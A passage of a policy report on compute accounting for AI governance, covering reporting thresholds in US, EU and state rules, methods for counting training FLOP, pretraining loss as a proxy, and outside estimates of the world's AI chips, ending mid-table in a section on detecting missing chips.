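President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required much more of the information needed for a compute ledger. Developers had to tell the federal government about current and planned training of models above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. They also had to report who held the finished model and how it performed in safety tests. Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second had to report its existence, location and computing power. The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help in cyberattacks.

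These thresholds didn't fit together very well. A cluster of 10^20 FLOP/s has about 100,000 H100s and could in theory complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in under 12 days. A site with 20,000 H100s has a fifth of that capacity, so its owner didn't have to report it. But those chips could exceed 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, as in the earlier example, and the developer did have to report a run of that size. The government could therefore have received an entry for a run with no matching entry for the chips. The order also defined a cluster as machines in a single data centre, so an owner with 150,000 H100s split equally between two sites was below the threshold at both.

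The Commerce Department tested the reporting with a survey of companies in 2024. In January 2024 it proposed the rule on foreign cloud customers, and in September its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent reporting system for training runs and computing clusters. Companies would have reported quarterly on their activities, including those planned for the next six months. The proposal covered American citizens, permanent residents and companies, and anyone else in the United States. An American developer training a model abroad would therefore have had to report, much as under the whole-run rule that solved the split-run example in the previous section. The proposal would not have covered a Canadian developer training in Brazil.

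Neither proposal had become final when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Other laws still use the order's thresholds, and the states' figure of 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" repeats its wording. They did not carry over its record of clusters, and no comparable federal duty has replaced it.

The federal approach in 2026 has relied on voluntary cooperation. On 3 August the White House announced that it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, but it didn't publish the document, the testing metrics or a starting date for the companies (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Companies may be giving the government compute figures under the framework, but outsiders can't check, and a company that leaves a voluntary scheme stops adding entries to the record.

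Federal policy could also weaken the state records. Eight days before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, President Trump issued an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the act could face such a challenge. A successful challenge would remove an American list of developers, though that list contains no compute figures.

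### Who records the chips

None of the five regimes in the table requires a company to report how many AI chips it holds. Annex XI of the EU's act comes closest, but it covers only the resources used for one model, which a developer can report without owning any chips. Executive Order 14110 did cover holdings, but only in clusters above its high threshold.

Export-control authorities also have records of the shipments they have licensed and the intended recipients. These records don't cover domestic sales or exports that need no licence, and they don't show where the chips are three years later. The American rule of November 2026 on remote use extends the permission requirement to more customers but doesn't create a census of chips.

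The other record, a European database set up by an EU regulation of 2024, is for energy policy. Data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment report their power capacity and energy use to it. By the earlier rule of thumb, 500 kilowatts would supply about 500 H100s, so the threshold is low enough to include any site that could matter for a large run. But the database covers power and general server capacity and doesn't list AI chips, and the power figure alone doesn't show whether a hall is full of H100s or ordinary web servers. It could still help an inspector decide which sites to visit.

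Hardly any national records of chips exist, so they can't yet be added up, with or without a global body. Governments that wanted to run the material balance described earlier would therefore have almost no declared chips to compare with production.

### One model in every regime

Suppose a Canadian company called Northlake, with revenue of $800 million, trains a language model using 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP between 1 March and 30 June 2027. It rents chips in Brazil for two thirds of the work and in India for the rest. In September it starts selling access to the model in the EU and the United States. Assume that all the rules described above are still in force and that Canada, Brazil and India have no reporting laws.

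At a steady pace, Northlake passes the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about eight days. It knew from the start that it would, and it plans to sell in Europe, so the safe course is to notify the Commission before training begins or shortly afterwards. The Commission then has one entry for the whole run, with evidence that it exceeds the threshold, but the exact total may stay in Northlake's technical documentation. That documentation doesn't have to break the total down by country, so the Commission may never learn about the compute used in Brazil and India.

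In the United States, Northlake publishes its transparency report in September and starts sending risk summaries to the state authorities. It registers in New York and Illinois before anyone there uses the model. Both states add its name to their public lists, but neither receives a compute figure. California has no such list. The federal government receives only the information Northlake volunteers. China receives nothing because Northlake doesn't offer the model there.

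Northlake is now on three official lists, one of models and two of companies. Adding up the entries would count one model three times. This duplication is easy to fix because the names match, but it would be harder to fix if the lists recorded amounts of compute. If Brazil and India introduced ledgers based on location, they would record 1.0 × 10^26 and 0.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Adding the Commission's entry of 1.5 × 10^26 for the whole run would give 3 × 10^26, twice the true amount, and no existing law gives each run a shared identifier that would let officials recognise the overlap.

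None of these lists includes the chips. The compute providers in Brazil and India file nothing, and neither the EU nor the American states require Northlake to identify them.

Small changes to the example remove most of the entries:

| Change to the example | EU | California | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | one entry for the model | report on Northlake's website, risk summaries to the state | the same, plus the company's name on both lists |
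| Revenue of $300 million | one entry for the model | report on the website | report on the website, no registration |
| Run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP | one entry for the model | nothing | nothing |
| Model kept for Northlake's own research in Canada | nothing | risk summaries, if the law reaches Northlake at all | nothing |

In the last case, a run 15 times the EU threshold could leave no entry in any register. Better sharing between the existing authorities wouldn't help, since none of them would have a record of the run. A reporting duty in Canada that covered Northlake's runs abroad would create one, and so would duties on the compute providers in Brazil and India. A global register would become useful for this model only after at least one of the three countries had passed such a law.

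## How training compute is measured and why counts differ

Even if Canada, Brazil and India all required Northlake to report the FLOP used to train its model, the three figures might differ. Developers estimate training compute rather than measure it directly, and they first have to decide which calculations count as training. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues found no standard method that covers all model designs and ways of training.

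### Two formulas

A developer can start from the chips:

compute = number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

The earlier site's 20,000 H100s each have a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s, for a combined peak of 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Over ninety days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the site could perform 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP at full speed. Utilisation is the share of that maximum that the training software achieves, which Erben and colleagues put between 20% and 60% for language models. At 40%, the run comes to 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Someone who knows the chips and the dates but not the utilisation is left with a threefold range, from 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP at 20% to 9.3 × 10^25 at 60%.

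The peak speed also depends on the number format. Chips can store each number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and each halving usually doubles the speed, roughly. Someone who applies the 16-bit speed to a run in 8 bits will then report about half the operations that the chips performed. The gain can be larger. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, puts 8-bit arithmetic on Nvidia's newer Rubin chips at 4.4 times the 16-bit speed.

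A developer can also start from the model:

compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A parameter is one of the model's adjustable settings, and a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. Processing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much, or 4 FLOP, which brings the total to about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. A model with 500 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

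The word "active" matters because many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. If the model in the example had 2 trillion parameters in total and used a quarter of them for each token, a regulator who put the total into the formula would get four times the right answer.

The formula leaves out some work, mainly the comparisons between tokens in the same passage, which take more computing as passages get longer. Erben and colleagues tested how much this matters on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that used very long passages in only about 5% of its training. The simple formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25, a small gap of about 6%. Both figures start from the model's design, so the test doesn't show how well the formula agrees with a count based on chips.

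Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had published enough for both. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with considerable variation. They also cite an earlier study in which the methods agreed to within a factor of two even when some of the inputs were guesses. That is close enough to track a trend over ten years, but it can be too loose for a legal threshold. If the threshold were 10^26, a developer might get 7 × 10^25 by one method and 1.4 × 10^26 by the other. Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean, the square root of their product. In this example it is 9.9 × 10^25, just under the threshold.

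Reporting both figures could also expose mistakes or cheating, but only if the two are independent. Erben and colleagues define utilisation as the number of tokens the chips process per second, divided by the most they could process given the model's design. To find that maximum, a developer needs the number of FLOP per token, which they would normally get from the second formula. The number of chips and the training time then cancel out, and the hardware method returns 6 × parameters × tokens whatever the chips did. An inspector who wants an independent check needs a utilisation figure from the chips' activity logs.

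Such logs contain every operation, including the repeated calculations that save memory, but not what each operation was for. Compute providers could confirm many of the hardware figures without learning the model's design, which is one reason Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method if a regulator uses only one. The parameter method can assign operations to particular stages of training, but it requires details about the model and its data that developers guard closely.

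### What counts as training

The choice of what to include usually matters more than the choice of formula. Erben and colleagues count a calculation only if it directly changes the finished model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's state at that moment.

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for general-purpose models include an annex on training compute. They start from recital 111 of the AI Act, which refers to activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, gives a shorter set of principles and mostly concerns the operations that go into the final model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, by Stephen Casper, Luke Bailey and Tim Schreier, has the broadest rule, which counts nearly all the computation a developer does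 on the way to the finished system.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act count the developer's later reinforcement learning and fine-tuning along with the original run, but neither has detailed rules for the cases below.

**Discarded experiments.** Developers try many versions of a model before settling on one. Erben and colleagues leave these trials out of the count because they add to general knowledge, as published research does, without changing the final model. The Frontier Model Forum also leaves them out. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the Commission counts computing that contributes directly to parameter updates, which would also exclude abandoned versions. Casper, Bailey and Schreier object that such exclusions let a developer leave a large part of a project uncounted. The boundary is also hard to enforce. If a run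 goes wrong after two months and the developer resumes from a copy saved after one, only the first month of that work is in the final model.

**Synthetic data.** Developers often train a model on text that another model wrote. Erben and colleagues exclude the compute used to generate this text, because developers can reuse the text for other models and auditors can't easily tell which model wrote it. They admit that this fits poorly with recital 111, which mentions synthetic data generation, and PPC Land reports that the Commission's guidelines count this compute.

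Erben and colleagues make an exception to their exclusion for material that a model produces for itself during training. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and only 10^11 FLOP to learn from it. They count both, because the games were useful only to the program at its skill level at the time. Leaving out the play would make the total about 500 times smaller. Language models now learn in a partly similar way through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens the approaches that score well, so a rule on self-generated material can affect a growing share of their compute.

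**Teacher models.** In distillation, a developer trains a model to imitate a stronger one, the teacher, and often gets good results with much less compute. Erben and colleagues count the operations the teacher performs while helping to train the new model, but not the teacher's own training. The European Commission, however, includes the original model's training compute when a developer distils a smaller version from it, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

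The Frontier Model Forum doesn't mention teacher models. Casper, Bailey and Schreier call this omission the distillation loophole. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a widely quoted budget of $6 million, which left out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model whose answers helped to train it. Their own rule exempts teachers that anyone can download for free, but regulators could still require a developer to include any model it had released itself in the previous six months or so. Without that condition, a company could publish a half-finished model, download it again and start counting from zero.

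Counting methods also differ for merged models. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and combines them into one mixture of experts. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, 10^25 FLOP, because they think combining models mostly pools the abilities they already have. The Frontier Model Forum would count all ten, or 10^26 FLOP, if the developer then trained the combined model as a whole. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that developers could use their method to hide compute, though they had seen no sign of anyone doing so. When a developer averages the parameters of models that share an early stage of training, Erben and colleagues count the shared stage once and add the compute from each model's separate training.

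**Low-precision arithmetic.** The Frontier Model Forum counts all operations equally, whether they use 32-bit or 8-bit numbers, and the American state laws don't distinguish between number formats either. This is reasonable for ordinary formats, since a 32-bit model performs only slightly better than a 16-bit one trained with the same number of operations.

Compute is harder to count for more extreme designs such as BitNet, which replaces most multiplications with very simple steps on one-bit numbers. Erben and colleagues suggest that the factor of 6 in the parameter formula might fall to about 0.16 for such a model. They get this number by dividing 6 by the energy saving, so it reflects electricity use rather than a count of steps. Under the Forum's rule, each simple step would still count as one operation, so the two totals for the same run could differ by a factor of ten or more.

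**Later fine-tuning.** All of these rules count further training by the original developer. Erben and colleagues would excuse developers from tracking minor items in detail if those items add up to less than 20% of the total. The Forum allows 5% for approximations. Casper, Bailey and Schreier would exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, provided the developer justifies the exemption to an auditor. Erben and colleagues advise against this exemption because safety training often improves a model's abilities.

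Under EU rules, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it adds more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If the original took 9 × 10^25 FLOP and another company adds 2.5 × 10^25, which is less than a third, that company does not become a provider. California's definition seems to combine the two amounts, which would give 1.15 × 10^26 FLOP and make the result a frontier model.

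### One project, four totals

Northlake now builds a second model. The final run takes 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and Northlake abandons experiments that took another 5 × 10^25. It spends 2 × 10^25 on generating synthetic data with a separate model, and 8 × 10^25 on training a teacher that it never releases. The effort of running the teacher is small enough to ignore. In units of 10^25 FLOP, the totals are:

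| Rules | Final run | Experiments | Synthetic data | Teacher | Total | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erben and colleagues | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | no |
| European Commission | 6 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 16 | yes |
| Frontier Model Forum | 6 | 0 | not mentioned | not mentioned | 6 | no |
| *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* | 6 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 21 | yes |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, read narrowly | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | no |

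Under the Commission's rules, the result depends on the teacher model's compute, since the total without it is 8 × 10^25. Casper, Bailey and Schreier's total is above 10^26 with or without the teacher, and would be 1.3 × 10^26 if Northlake had used a free teacher from another company.

In the EU these differences don't affect whether Northlake has to notify, because even the lowest total is six times the threshold of 10^25. They matter a great deal in New York, where, on a narrow reading, neither the model nor its teacher exceeds 10^26 operations. The project alone therefore wouldn't require Northlake to register, even though it used more than 2 × 10^26 in total. A court might count generating the synthetic data as part of the original training run, but that total would still be only 8 × 10^25.

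### Why the totals don't add up

If four countries each had a developer with exactly this project and each country used a different one of the first four rules in the table, their registers would show 6, 16, 6 and 21 × 10^25 FLOP, which add up to 4.9 × 10^26. The four final runs took 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP and all the work together took 8.4 × 10^26, so the sum measures neither. Two countries would report a model above 10^26 FLOP and two would not, although the models are identical. An agreed counting basis for assigning projects to countries wouldn't help, since everyone already agrees on that.

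A narrow count also makes hidden runs harder to find. If all of Northlake's work took place at one site, the chips there performed at least 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP. An inspector who subtracts the declared 6 × 10^25 is left with 1.5 × 10^26 unexplained, more than enough for an undeclared run above the threshold. Northlake could explain the difference truthfully, but the register wouldn't contain the information needed to check its explanation.

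If every country used the broadest rule, which includes the teacher's compute, some compute would be counted more than once. Suppose a developer in one country trains a teacher with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, and companies in three other countries each use it to train a model with a final run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Each of the three companies reports 10 × 10^25, and the teacher's developer reports 8 × 10^25. The registers add up to 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, but the chips performed only 1.4 × 10^26. A rule that includes only final runs would give the right sum here, but it would leave out most of the work in Northlake's case.

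Lawmakers wrote these rules to classify models. To judge how capable a model may be, it makes sense to count all the computation that contributed to it, even if some of it also contributed to other models. But a world total must count each operation exactly once.

Itemised entries could serve both national thresholds and a world total. Casper, Bailey and Schreier propose that developers describe each activity separately, with the method of calculation and the resulting compute. If a register gave the teacher model's training its own line and run number, the entry for every model trained with the teacher's help could cite that number. Each government could then apply its own threshold rule to the lines, and anyone compiling a world total would add each line once. However, the lines would show competitors or spies how a developer divides its effort, which is more sensitive than a single total.

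### When a correct count picks out the wrong models

Counting training compute more accurately won't help if compute no longer tracks what governments care about. The European Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, but considers it the best approach for now.

Erben and colleagues described in 2025 two ways that training compute could fail as a proxy for a model's abilities. Developers might keep improving an existing model with additional training that barely raises its total compute. In a small-scale example in their study, a model with 1.3 billion parameters improved from 45% to 68% on a school mathematics test with about 2% more compute. They thought such training could make compute thresholds useless, but saw no sign yet that it was happening on the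 necessary scale. The more pressing problem, in their view, was that better algorithms might reduce the compute required for a given ability faster than developers increase the compute they use.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the same figure as McCandlish, less than 10^26 FLOP for most of that year's Claude models. backslashN noted that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, so omitting those stages doesn't explain why it is low. McCandlish attributed many of the recent gains to better algorithms. IT之家 reported that McCandlish also said relying on the 10^26 FLOP threshold alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, outside the scope of regulation.

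Nesov pointed out that the strongest Claude models may well have taken more than 10^26 FLOP to train. If so, the threshold still covers the strongest models. But it would miss models that were at the frontier only months earlier.

The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold. Anthropic has proposed 10^25, which would bring more of its own models under regulation. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. Erben and colleagues had recommended that the EU raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, so that officials could concentrate on the 10 or 20 most advanced models. A low threshold would also cover many older models that nobody considers dangerous any more. Both recommendations make sense for their own purpose, but no single threshold can cover every strong model and keep the list short.

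At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days needs about 32,000 H100s, while a run of 10^25 needs about 3,200. If a dangerous model requires only the smaller amount, many more sites and countries could host its training, and international records could miss a hidden run if monitoring failed at any one of them. backslashN called Anthropic's figures bad news for most proposed agreements that depend on verifying compute. Some of those proposals assume that inspectors can watch every cluster large enough to matter. Nesov replied that the damage depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need, and that even with the latest methods a model like the strongest Claude of mid-2026 might still take about 10^26 FLOP. That estimate rests on guesses about the sizes of Anthropic's models.

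The objection applies less strongly to chip ledgers than to registers of large runs. McCandlish said that compute remains an important basis for AI research, and a company with ten times the chips can run ten times as many experiments to find better algorithms. A company's total computing power could therefore be informative even if none of its runs crosses a threshold.

### Measuring the model instead

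In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues for comparing developers by pretraining loss, a measure that would take better algorithms into account. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

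Pachocki argues that new abilities come mainly from better prediction, whether from more chips or better methods. OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, measured on a fixed set of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when losses reach 0.68 to 0.70. Under the proposal, developers would agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models better.

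*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commenter who thought perplexity was a much better direction than compute alone, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A FLOP count does not measure those efficiency gains.

But loss misses other progress that a FLOP count includes. As Kaplan explained in reply, it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives figures from that reply for several OpenAI models, along with their scores on an index of general capability:

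| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored well below o3. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, had nearly the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140. All three had been released before Erben and colleagues published their study, but outsiders had no loss figures, so they couldn't tell how much of the improvement came after pretraining.

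Kaplan also warned that a limit on loss could push developers towards reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. According to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Anthropic's reply also warned that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) share this worry in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, arguing that unused methods would pile up and that someone could steal them or use them all at once when the limit ended. They still support the proposal as a start because they expect the benefit of the delay to outweigh the harm from the later jump.

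Losses are also hard to compare, partly because developers split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models have the same total loss of 900 on a passage. If one developer splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, the losses per token are 0.90 and 0.72, and the second model looks far closer to Pachocki's range. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead is an easy fix. Companies would also need a shared test set, because each has so far measured loss on its own code. Larsen and colleagues think a competent third party could provide the test set.

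Deliberate manipulation would be harder to deal with. Larsen and colleagues describe a very capable model that gives zero probability to every token containing the letter Z, so its loss on normal text is infinite. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one, or be unable to tell whether an unusual training method was a trick.

Even an honestly reported loss can rank two models wrongly. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that lower perplexity doesn't always identify the more accurate model, because perplexity also depends on confidence. Suppose one model answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 99%. Another is right 85% of the time and always gives its chosen answer 85%. The more accurate model has a loss of about 0.47, against 0.42 for the other, because each confident mistake adds a lot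 to its loss.

A register could use both measures. Loss, together with tests of ability, could help decide which models to include, even some that took little compute. But loss can't replace FLOP in compute accounting, because adding up the losses of models in different countries gives a meaningless number. An inspector can also compare a declared number of operations with the chips at a site and the days they ran, whereas checking a declared loss requires access to the model and test texts that its developer has never seen.

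## Outside estimates of the world's AI chips and training runs

No government or international body publishes a total for the world's AI chips or training runs. The most detailed figures come from Epoch AI, a private research group. It works from company accounts, customs statistics and satellite pictures, and it cannot demand records. If outsiders can already calculate the total accurately, governments have less reason to build a global register.

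### From revenue to chips

Nvidia doesn't regularly disclose how many AI chips it sells, but it has to report its revenue to investors. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, uses that revenue to estimate the number. For each quarter, the researchers split Nvidia's revenue from AI computing among chip models with the help of the company's comments to investors, then divide each model's share by its estimated average price.

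The result depends heavily on the assumed price per chip. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue up to October 2025 to the H100 and its close successor, the H200, which together make up most of Nvidia's Hopper generation. That revenue implies 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000. H100 prices in press and analyst reports range from $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some are for the chip alone and others are a share of the price of a complete server.

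The researchers use different methods for other companies. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and buys them through the chip company Broadcom, so the researchers estimate Google's spending from Broadcom's statements and the chips' price from production costs plus a profit margin. For Amazon, they rely mainly on one company disclosure and what they know about its large data centres, and they have the least confidence in this estimate. For Huawei, they combine outside analysts' figures.

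The researchers then convert every chip into H100-equivalents by comparing its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic with the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100s. Epoch AI says the choice of number format seldom matters much, but it could for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. If they are 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic, as Nesov wrote, and the H100 is only about twice as fast, then a Rubin chip counts for about 2.2 times as many H100s on the 8-bit scale as on the 16-bit one. Two national ledgers would therefore have to use the same number format before anyone added them up.

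### How accurate the estimates are

Most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals span about a factor of two, or 1.5 times in either direction from the central figure. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provided a rare chance to check the central figures by disclosing how many chips the company had shipped through October 2025, outside China:

| Generation | Epoch AI's model | Nvidia's disclosure |
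|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4.3 million | 4 million |
| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3 million |
| Total chips | 6.84 million | 7 million |

The totals differ by only 2%, because the Hopper estimate is too high and the estimate for Blackwell, the next generation, is too low. But a Blackwell chip is roughly 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so the gap grows to 7% in H100-equivalents, with about 10.7 million in the model and 11.5 million in the disclosure. The researchers have better evidence on Nvidia than on any other company, and Huang's numbers are rounded. This is a good result for an outside estimate, but it may not be accurate enough to find missing chips.

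The database also includes chips that have been delivered but may still be waiting for installation, and it doesn't subtract those that owners have retired, so its count can differ from the number of chips in use. It focuses on the largest designers and leaves out Nvidia's gaming chips, which some AI researchers use.

Chip counts can be checked independently further up the supply chain. Epoch AI's *Data on AI chip components* converts chip volumes into the amounts of silicon wafers, advanced packaging and high-speed memory needed to make them. If a designer reported far fewer chips than its supplies could produce, the difference would need an explanation. An official register could use the same method to check manufacturers' declarations.

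### The total and who has it

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates that figure to 8 January 2026 and says the chips need over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City consumes.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly 25% of the world's stock. This implies a larger world total of about 20 million. Three months of growth would be enough to explain the difference between the two totals.

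Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. All five are American, so one government could obtain most of the figures for a world total by questioning five companies. This supports the argument that a few national ledgers could cover much of the world total.

Chinese companies owned just over 5%. But when Epoch AI used customs records and domestic production data to estimate where chips had ended up since 2022, it put China's share at about 10% and the United States' at 72%. The estimate by owner leaves out smuggled chips and covers a shorter period, so counting by owner instead of location explains only part of the gap between 5% and 10%. The 71% for the five companies and the 72% for the United States are close by coincidence, since the companies have data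 centres abroad and other firms own chips in the United States.

Counts of chips by owner or by location don't show who uses them. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) notes this for ownership, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes it for location. For example, OpenAI gets most of its computing from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets most of its from Google and Amazon. A separate database, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users*, estimates how much computing each large developer uses, regardless of who owns the chips. Outsiders have begun to produce totals by owner, location and user, though with much wider margins of error than official records could have.

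### How quickly a ledger goes out of date

Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, calculated that total capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Growth has slowed since then. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the growth in total capacity at 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace, if the stock was 20 million at the end of 2025, it would have passed 40 million by the end of September 2026.

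A ledger that lists every chip in the world on the day it closes, and that nobody then updates, would cover the following share of the stock:

| Age of the ledger | Stock growing 3.3-fold a year | Stock growing 2.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 91% | 92% |
| 3 months | 74% | 79% |
| 6 months | 55% | 62% |
| 12 months | 30% | 38% |

An annual census would therefore be badly wrong for most of the year. Countries also have to count their chips on the same date. If one country counts in January and another in July, the sum won't be the world total on either date, and chips that moved from the first country to the second in between will be counted twice.

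Counting chips without recording their model would be misleading too. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, around 65% more than in the quarter before, but the computing power shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents because the newer chips were faster. Those shipments equalled about a tenth of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

### Mapping the data centres

Sales figures don't show where the chips went after delivery. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* instead uses satellite images and building permits to estimate the power and computing capacity of individual sites. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power.

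The map covers so much with so few sites because the biggest ones are so large. With a world stock of about 40 million H100-equivalents, the average site on the map would hold about 200,000. A training run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days needs about 32,000 H100s, less than a thousandth of the stock. So the map can track the largest projects well and still miss many places where someone could exceed 10^26 FLOP.

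The gaps are probably uneven. The method can cover China. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch AI's earlier data on computing clusters, treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because they included only verified systems and China publishes little about its computing infrastructure. An American official who wants a world total mainly to learn about China will therefore find the outside estimates weakest for that country.

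### Training runs

Estimates of individual runs are much less reliable. *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Bachler, Ritchie and Ortiz-Ospina, 2026), written for the website Our World in Data, examined a chart of the compute behind notable AI models since 1950. Companies had reported only a few of the figures, and most were indirect estimates by Epoch AI. With the 30-fold error mentioned earlier, a run estimated at 10^26 FLOP could actually have used 3 × 10^24, well below the EU's threshold, or 3 × 10^27.

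Ritchie points out that the half of the models with no estimate are mostly frontier models. In a timeline of the leading models, no figure came directly from a company, and almost every model from the past year lacked even a crude estimate. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. With so few recent figures, someone may well have trained a larger model since.

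Chips are easier to estimate than training runs because their sales show up in company revenue. The total also covers millions of chips, and mistakes about one chip model can partly cancel mistakes about another. A training run adds to a company's costs, but the accounts don't separate it from experiments or from answering customers' requests. A developer's chip count puts an upper limit on the size of its largest run, but the limit is usually very high. At 10^15 FLOP/s each and 40% utilisation, the 20 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2025 could have performed about 2.5 × 10^29 FLOP in a year, enough for 2,500 training runs of 10^26 FLOP each.

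Bachler and colleagues want companies to publish the compute of each model, which companies could do immediately because they already have the numbers. One reader of Ritchie's newsletter replied that companies count FLOP differently and wouldn't produce consistent statistics. The earlier example of one project with four totals supports that objection, but those totals differed by a factor of 3.5, which is a much smaller problem than an error of a factor of 30.

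### Looking for missing chips

With a figure for the world's chips, the material balance described earlier becomes a subtraction:

unexplained chips = chips produced − chips declared − chips lost or retired

Suppose manufacturers have made 10 million H100-equivalents, all countries together declare 9.2 million, and none has been lost or retired. That leaves 0.8 million unexplained. At 10^15 FLOP/s each and 40% utilisation, these chips could perform 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, or 25 times a threshold of 10^26. With 8-bit arithmetic, which the H100 performs about twice as fast, the total would be about 5 × 10^27.

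Now suppose the production figure is uncertain by 5%:

| Chips actually produced | Chips declared | Unexplained | Possible training in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 million | 9.2 million | 0.3 million | 0.9 × 10^27 FLOP |
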